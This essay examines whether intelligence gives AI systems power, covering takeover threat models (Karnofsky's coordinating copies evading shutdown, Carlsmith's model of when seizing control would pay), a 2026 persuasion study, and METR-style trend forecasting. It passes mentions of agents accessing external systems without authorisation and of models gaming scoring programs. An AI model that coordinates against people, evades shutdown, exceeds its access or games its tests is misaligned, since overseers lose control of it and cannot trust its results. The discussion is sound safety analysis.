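An AI system could prove a famous theorem and still have no power over anyone. In a May 2026 essay, Patel argues that people who fear AI often confuse intelligence with power, the ability to get one's way.

Patel came to this view after someone challenged his broad definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. They pointed out that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Patel saw that he had more or less defined intelligence as power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it, since, as Patel notes, physicists don't run the world.

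Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and it gives its president a lot of authority. Games such as Go and Diplomacy encourage the wrong intuition about power because they reward strategic reasoning and leave out almost everything else. AI companies are making their systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel doubts that this makes them much better at gaining power. He accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

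### Politicians think too

Patel's observation about leaders is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaders, like the Swedish chief executives, would seldom be the most intelligent people around even if intelligence mattered a great deal. One of Patel's readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Presumably they could not, so intelligence matters at least up to a point.

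Other readers objected that Patel equates intelligence with scientific or technical ability. Guessing a rival's intentions, choosing allies and finding the words to win over a crowd also take thought. Stalin may have had great cognitive ability of a kind that IQ tests miss. On this view, physicists and politicians have different cognitive skills, and one machine could have both sets. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay imagines an AI system with a great physicist's grasp of what technology makes possible and Trump's feel for people.

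This objection seems right, but two parts of Patel's argument still hold. First, training a system to code may not teach it to handle people, although developers also train chatbots on human ratings, which reward answers that people like. Second, authority isn't a skill, so someone as shrewd and charming as a president still can't order a missile strike without holding the office.

The contrast between outcompeting and outthinking is harder to maintain. One commenter on Patel's essay pointed out that Amazon beats its rivals because, as an organisation, it thinks hard about supply chains, stock and land. If an automated firm wins because its AI systems make better decisions, then intelligence has brought it power through the market. Another commenter thought Patel's picture should reassure nobody, because AI systems can communicate with each other much more easily than with people, and a system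 that can copy itself and share its memories is already a collective. Still, a firm that grows by trading depends on customers, courts and regulators, so people would have more chances to restrain it than to restrain a secret schemer.

### A genius in the Stone Age

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from inherited knowledge, but also from banks, instant messaging and the huge number of people he can deal with.

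Grace takes the cultural account of human dominance further, arguing that someone twice as clever as everyone else earns a bigger share of the technology everyone can buy, rather than getting technology that is twice as good. The atomic bomb took a hundred thousand people several years to build, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. So there is little reason to expect a machine somewhat cleverer than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society can. It would more likely do paid work, and if its owners kept the money, it would gain little to build power with.

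She also doubts that people would trust such a machine. Employers can't check an AI system's values, so they have a reason to prefer a person with simpler tools, even if the system would have behaved well. The difference in ability between the system and that person may also be small, because people become more capable as their tools improve. An AI agent that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using an image generator.

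Some of Grace's evidence is weak. She notes that elephants don't rule gnats and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. But elephants have little to gain from ruling gnats, and Mensa isn't trying to gain power.

Her theoretical question is better. Suppose that David starts with far more money, allies and status than Charlotte, who is more intelligent. Grace knows of no reason to think that Charlotte must eventually win. One possible reason is that intelligence makes Charlotte's resources grow faster. If David starts with R times as much as she has, and her growth rate is higher than his by d a year, she catches up after

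t = ln(R) / d years

If David starts with 1,000 times as much as Charlotte and her growth rate is 20 percentage points higher than his, she catches up in about 35 years. If it is 2 points higher, she takes about 345 years. In both cases, she catches up only if David doesn't use his head start to stop her.

Grace does expect AI systems to be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating, and she concedes that systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations probably could take over. The total amount of thinking AI systems do may therefore matter more than how clever each one is.

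### Three hundred million copies

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. His main argument assumes only that an AI system can do whatever a person could do while working remotely at a computer, though he thinks vastly superhuman systems would be dangerous too.

The argument relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky supposes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing that went into training could then run the system for

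10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough for about 300 million copies to run for a year each. They would outnumber the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one, and would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

Both figures in this calculation are guesses. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would be 30 million copies. That would still be an enormous workforce, so the argument doesn't depend much on the exact number.

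Power depends much more on coordination than on intelligence. Karnofsky sets aside why AI systems would attack people and asks what would happen if they did so together. He argues that they could be dangerous without bodies, since we would worry about a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks the checks that some people expect AI systems of different companies and governments to place on one another would fail if the systems sided with each other against humans. He also expects that a large population of AI systems could avoid being switched off by finding somewhere safe to run, perhaps with human allies.

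That last reply is the weakest. The copies would have to plan together without their owners stopping them, and enough people would have to help, though Cortés also recruited most of his army after he landed. Grace points out that most of AI systems' work might go into the tasks their owners set, leaving little for their own schemes. But a little could be enough, since one per cent of 300 million copies is 3 million, more than the US armed forces.

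### When would seeking power pay?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up the question that Karnofsky sets aside. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as strategy, hacking or persuasion. Patel's complaint doesn't apply here, because Carlsmith includes these abilities in his definition instead of assuming that they come with intelligence.

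He divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
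| Some systems seek power in unintended and very damaging ways | 65% |
| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss ruins humanity's long-term future | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives a risk of about 5 per cent, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10 per cent. The fifth premise is most relevant to whether intelligence brings power. Even if very capable systems were already seeking power and doing great damage, he thought it more likely than not that people would stop them from taking over.

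In an interview with Patel, Carlsmith said that an AI system's choice becomes much more complicated when power is widely distributed and developers have partly succeeded in shaping its values. It then matters what the system stands to gain, how likely it is to succeed and how good its alternative is. In a simple model, trying to take control pays only if

p × G + (1 − p) × L > A

Here p is the chance that an attempt to gain control succeeds, G is how much the system values having control, L is how much it values the result of a failed attempt, and A is how much it values the result of cooperating. If the system values control at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 60, the attempt is better than cooperating only when p is above 60 per cent. If it values cooperation at 90, p has to be above 90 per cent.

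More intelligence would probably raise p, but people can lower p by limiting what the system has access to, or raise A by giving the system more of what it wants. Grace makes a similar point about her own goals. Taking over the universe might help her find good romance, but it would take far too much effort to be worth considering.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe the feared catastrophe as a chain in which greater capability leads to greater power, which leads to a loss of human control, and they want to break it at the first step by keeping power away from capable systems. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think that nobody can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they try to make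 sure that it will have good aims.

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. By that measure, modern humans are "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors, although their biology has barely changed. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. To limit AI's power, they recommend methods from other kinds of engineering, such as audits, automatic circuit breakers and the "principle of least privilege", which gives a program access only to what its task requires. They expect companies to adopt such controls partly out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using.

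Their best example is self-driving cars. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record, and fell behind partly because it lost its licence. This shows that a regulator can take back authority from a company whose machines behave badly. It is weaker evidence about systems that would try to keep their authority, since Cruise's cars had no such aim.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander replies on behalf of the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overtake people within a few years. He defends the word "superintelligence" by arguing that some differences in intelligence are clear even when others are not. Nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was clearly cleverer than a tree shrew. Size works the same way, since it may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person,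 but a jumbo jet certainly is. Alexander cites a joke paper that applies the usual objections to size and concludes that no machine could be larger than a human.

Alexander's more important objection is that controls will fail against AI systems that are much more capable than humans and try to get around them. Ordinary computer security assumes that you know which programs you can trust, and that your attackers won't devote a whole country's resources to you. Spy agencies can't assume either. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry that its own employees are working for Russia. Alexander thinks controls are invaluable while AI systems are close to human ability, so his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is largely about how capable the systems will become.

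OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had accessed external computer systems without authorisation. Limits on access can therefore already fail, although gaining access to a system is far less than having lasting power over it.

### Out-talking the experts

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their self-interest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) has since provided the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

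In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI model. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's views, compared with a chat about a neutral topic:

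| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13 to 14 |

The debaters were well placed to succeed. They included four world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, 43 of them spent eight more hours using a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

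The models' advantage over the debaters seems to come from how fast and how much they write. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and they made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

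So the models didn't win by making cleverer arguments than the debaters. But even when slowed down, they matched champions who had practised against AI, and no human mind can compose 294 relevant words in an instant.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They first talked to either an AI model or a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

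This result doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction. They had dismissed an earlier test in which people could give up £20, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. Persuading someone to give away a few pence is also very different from persuading them to hand over their savings or a password. But Narayanan and Kapoor based their prediction on the belief that humans are already close to the limit of what persuasion can do, and that belief now looks doubtful.

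When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and it might be harder for an AI to be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

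One of Patel's readers imagined an election in which one candidate could speak individually to every voter and the other couldn't. AI could make that possible, if messaging platforms allowed it. Because the persuasive effect of a conversation fades, the candidate would have to reach voters shortly before the election or keep talking to them, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The advantage would come mostly from the number of conversations, so the AI might not need to be more persuasive than a good canvasser.

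### Authority that people hand over

Winning that election would give power to the candidate, not to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies that build the models could also gain power by deciding which positions their models argue for. Patel's automated firms would likewise give power to their owners, who receive the profits. AI systems would hold power themselves only if people left decisions to them or if the systems took control without permission.

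People have begun to rely on AI systems for advice without formally deciding to. Alexander cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. A doctor who asks for advice still has the authority to ignore it. But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that requiring a person to approve every AI decision would usually end in rubber-stamping or in losing to less careful competitors. If nobody has time to question an AI system's recommendations, the system is in effect making the decisions.

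This route to power requires a system good enough that people stop checking its work. Beyond that, extra intelligence probably matters less than how cheap and fast the system is, and whether competitors are using something similar. Human-level ability is enough for Karnofsky's route, but it also requires enormous numbers of copies that share the same aims, and the computers to run them. Economic competition requires money and the legal right to own property, which for now belong to the people and companies behind AI systems.

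Intelligence matters most when a system could gain power without anyone's consent, for example by inventing a decisive weapon, finding flaws in other people's software or planning a deception that well-informed people would miss. Nobody knows how much power a superhuman system could gain in these ways. It is easier to foresee people giving AI systems power by delegating authority to them. A company that lets an AI system approve its purchases gives it power over every supplier, even if the system is no more intelligent than the buyer it replaces.

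## How are AI capability trends extrapolated?

How soon people will hand over that much authority depends partly on how fast AI systems improve. Forecasters usually estimate the rate of improvement by testing a series of models, drawing a line through the results and extending it. They disagree mostly about what to measure, which years to include and what level of ability would matter.

### Biological anchors

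Older forecasts extrapolated computing power instead of ability. The most influential was *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and looked to biology for comparisons. One was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, then over about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, it does

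10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

Cotra's highest anchor, about 10⁴¹ operations, was an estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems carried out during evolution. Most of the others were estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network comparable to a brain. She weighted the anchors, then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much developers would spend. From these she forecast the year when somebody could afford a large enough training run. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

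The highest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the brain's 10²⁴ operations, so the forecast date depended heavily on the weight given to each anchor. The method also counted computation rather than performance, which made it hard to tell from a new model's abilities whether the forecast was on course.

Benchmarks, or standard tests of performance, had a different problem. AI models soon get nearly full marks on any benchmark, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Forecasters therefore had only a series of short trends to extrapolate from.

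### How to measure a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got around this by using human working time as a common scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version:

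1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest take many hours. A computer can score all of them.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average try most of the tasks, working as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
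3. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates and draws a line through them.

The curve in the fourth step is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. One way of writing it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

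Here p is the model's chance of success on a task, t is the time a person takes to do it, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b measures how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of success on a 4-hour task, 50 per cent on a 16-hour task and 20 per cent on a 64-hour task.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, and an AI system that succeeds is typically several times faster. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chances on individual tasks of that length can differ widely. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A set of separate short tasks doesn't count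 as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up.

### The choice of years

On a logarithmic scale, the horizons lie close to a straight line, which means that they double at regular intervals. The first five estimates below are as Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, rounded them:

| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% success |
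|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra reflects a new set of tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and added tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

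If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months, then after m months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(m / D)

The estimated doubling time, D, depends on which models are included in the fit. In its January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A longer window provides more data but includes early models built very differently from current ones. With a shorter window, which reflects current methods, forecasters may mistake a temporary burst for a lasting trend.

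Recent progress may be a temporary burst. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, so it works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training makes up a sizable share of developers' computing. At that point, companies can no longer easily increase it tenfold, as they could when it used little of their computing power.

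In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes having to choose between the two rates in January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. At slightly fewer than two doublings a year, the horizon would have reached a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent rate was real, but by March she already thought this was much too low.

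### From 16 hours to a month

METR counts a working month as 167 hours. Starting from the 16 hours of Claude Mythos Preview, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

The date then depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 13 to 14 months | Spring 2027 |
| 196 days | 22 months | January 2028 |

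The starting point is as uncertain as the rate. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using, so 16 hours is a lower bound, and a few different results could have changed it. If the true figure was 32 hours, each date moves earlier by one doubling time, which is between three and six and a half months. If we start instead from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours, a working week, reaching a month takes about 2.1 more doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would happen in about April 2027.

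Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that, if their test results carried over to real software work, AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Even if the results do carry over, a system with a one-month time horizon would fail at about half of the tasks of that length.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score per model, combined from many benchmarks. Like the time horizon, it is a way of comparing models that took different tests. It assumes that a model's score s on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

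s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The value of *a* measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI jointly estimates *C* for every model and both *a* and *D* for every benchmark. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common, but models released between them share tests with each and so link the two. Epoch AI set the arbitrary units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, GPT-6 Astra scores 167.

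According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

Forecasters often convert ECI points into time horizons to make them easier to interpret. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Vinding placed among the sceptics of an intelligence explosion, reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon has gone with a gain of about five ECI points. By this rule of thumb, a gain of 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and a gain of 16.4 points is one every 3.7 months. Both rates are close to METR's recent estimates, but the agreement is mild reassurance at best, because the two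 measures cover many of the same models and rely heavily on tests with checkable answers.

The same progress looks steady in ECI points but explosive when converted to hours. This illustrates Chalmers's argument that talk of proportional gains in intelligence only makes sense on a particular scale. The index is good evidence that one model is more capable than another, but weaker evidence of how much more useful the better model is, because a rise from 150 to 160 may matter far more, or far less, than a rise from 130 to 140.

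### Few long tasks

Estimating a model's time horizon reliably requires tasks that it can do and harder ones that it can't. In a progress report, METR (2026) explains that most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so few tasks were left to show where its ability ended. Its estimated horizon is 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's David Rein warned people to take the noise in these estimates seriously, and Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Completion times for the longest tasks are also more often guesses, so it is uncertain where those tasks belong on the scale.

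Because there are so few long tasks, decisions about cheating can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. Models sometimes get a high score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, and METR's reviewers decide which successes to count. Suppose that a set contains six tasks of about 16 hours and a model succeeds in 18 of its 36 attempts. If the reviewers reject all six successes on one task, the success rate drops from 50 to 33 per cent. With b equal to 1, this cuts the horizon implied by these tasks from 16 hours to 8. In practice, the estimate would fall by less because it also depends on the model's results on shorter tasks.

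Forecasts also depend on the success rate required. Naam puts the 80 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours, a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. That gap is two doublings, so at one doubling every four months, 80 per cent success on month-long tasks would come about eight months after 50 per cent success. Many jobs need much higher reliability than 80 per cent. If the curve relating success rate to task length kept its shape, the same model's 99 per cent horizon would be about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish such figures, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. It finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates.

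### Clean tasks and messy jobs

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. The people it times don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours. Naam reports estimates that someone who already knows the project could be up to ten times faster.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin thinks the tasks are too artificial for us to learn much about jobs from them. He cites METR's own list of differences from real work: few tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of scarce resources, and none involves working with or against anyone else. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects the scale itself, because he thinks it is a flawed premise to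 measure difficulty by human time. In one example, experts took almost 24 hours on average to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones. A task can take that long because each step is hard or because there are many easy steps, and AI systems may do much better on one kind than the other.

These are good reasons not to read a time horizon as the number of hours of someone's job that an AI can do, but they cast less doubt on the trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and computer use, though with less reliable data. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. The trend may therefore be fairly general, even though horizons reach a given length at different dates in different domains.

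Progress is harder to track on work that can't be scored automatically. METR's November update included some of this work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two ratings are too few to extrapolate a trend from, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

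METR has also tried measuring AI capability by spending instead of pass-or-fail scores. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system produce the same improvement. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300, and above those budgets people achieved more improvement for the same money.

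The best evidence about real jobs comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed tasks that its own researchers gave them:

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Even in October, the agents failed at more than half of the two- to four-hour tasks, whereas METR's tests suggest a horizon of a working week. Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear or impossible requests. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and he argues that the gap is widening.

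OpenAI's own figures suggest why people can disagree about how fast real-world ability is growing. Fitting METR's curve to the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives a 50 per cent horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than in METR's tests. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Two points are very little to fit a curve to, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Still, forecasting when AI can attempt a month-long project may need a different trend line from forecasting when a company can leave it unsupervised.

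### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, extrapolates furthest. The first milestone it forecasts is an automated coder, which could replace an AI company's whole programming staff. Later milestones include a system that can fully automate AI research, and superintelligence.

To forecast when the automated coder will arrive, the project needs a figure for the time horizon such a system would have. METR's data can't provide this figure, because nobody has observed the milestone. A forecaster has to judge how much longer than a month or a year the horizon on clean tests must be before a system can handle messy work in a real company.

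The project also has to decide whether the doublings will keep taking the same time. Its 2025 forecast gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. The effect is small at first and then very large. This table starts from a 16-hour horizon and a first doubling of four months:

| Horizon required | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
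|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 3.4 | 14 months | 12 months |
| 1 working year | 7.0 | 28 months | 21 months |
| 10 working years | 10.3 | 41 months | 26 months |
| 100 working years | 13.6 | 54 months | 30 months |

With shrinking doublings, the total time can never exceed 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so the model reaches an infinite horizon by then. One argument for this model is that people can carry on with projects of any length, so a system that matched them at everything would have no finite horizon, which steady doubling never produces. Another is that AI might speed up its own development. However, METR compared several curves on the models released up to March 2025, and steady exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Growth has been faster since 2024, but a single increase in speed when reasoning models arrived could explain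 that. The assumption of ever-faster doublings is therefore based mostly on arguments about the future, not on the measured trend.

The project has moved its dates a long way as it revised such assumptions. In its December 2025 model, the central estimates were May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. In the Japanese commentary *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, Isshiki (2026) attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips, which the earlier model had largely left out. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that by February the group expected human-level AI between 2029 and 2032, after judging that progress was about two-thirds as fast as in its original scenario.

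In November 2026, the project updated its forecast again after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led many people to expect faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He presents this as a disagreement with the project, which implies that the project puts the chance at 50 per cent or more. He also warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically. In the table, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, which puts a horizon of 100 working years 30 months away. That horizon would be 24 months away if each doubling took 15 per cent less time than the last, and 54 months away if the doubling time stayed constant.

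## How reliable is trend extrapolation?

Trend extrapolation assumes that a past trend will continue. Researchers can test that assumption on older technologies by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only data available by an earlier year, then comparing it with what happened.

### Cost curves

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several rules for predicting costs against historical data on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Two rules did about equally well, with Wright's law slightly more accurate than Moore's law. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, proposed in 1936, it falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that Wright's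 law has only a small lead, and that when one rule misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction.

The two rules are hard to tell apart because production of nearly every technology grew exponentially, and in that case they give the same forecast. If AI progress depends on time, the trend will continue whatever developers do, but if it depends on effort, progress will slow when effort stops growing. AI capabilities have improved while spending on computing rose very fast, so we can't tell from past trends what would happen if spending levelled off.

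Extrapolation gets worse with distance, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly. They assumed that a technology improves at a steady average rate, with a random shock each year that is never undone. If a forecaster estimates the rate from m years of data and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ² / m

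The first term comes from the yearly shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the growth rate, which adds more error with each year forecast. A forecast 20 years ahead has a typical error ten times the size of one year's shock if it is based on five years of data, and 6.7 times if it is based on 16.

Farmer and Lafond checked this against more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies. The errors were larger than the simple formula predicts, because good years tend to follow good years, but as expected, they were larger for forecasts further ahead. For example, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The extra ten years widened the range from a factor of 4 to a factor of about 27.

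Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they used more years of data, up to the 16 years they tested. This is a reason to estimate METR's doubling time from all the years since 2019 rather than only those since 2024, but not a decisive one, because reasoning models may have changed the underlying rate.

They also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable. For the fastest ones, a typical yearly shock equaled roughly nine months of progress. If AI time horizons behaved the same way, a three-year forecast based on five years of data would typically be off by about 20 months of progress. This is only a rough guide, because a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while the cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, fell by more than half each year.

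Cost curves have a good record partly because of how Farmer and Lafond chose the technologies. They started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. One was nuclear power, which got more expensive. They therefore tested whether established progress continues, but not whether a promising technology will start to improve. Even among the 53 they kept, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecasts made more than 11 years ahead, although there is little data at that range.

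### Sudden jumps

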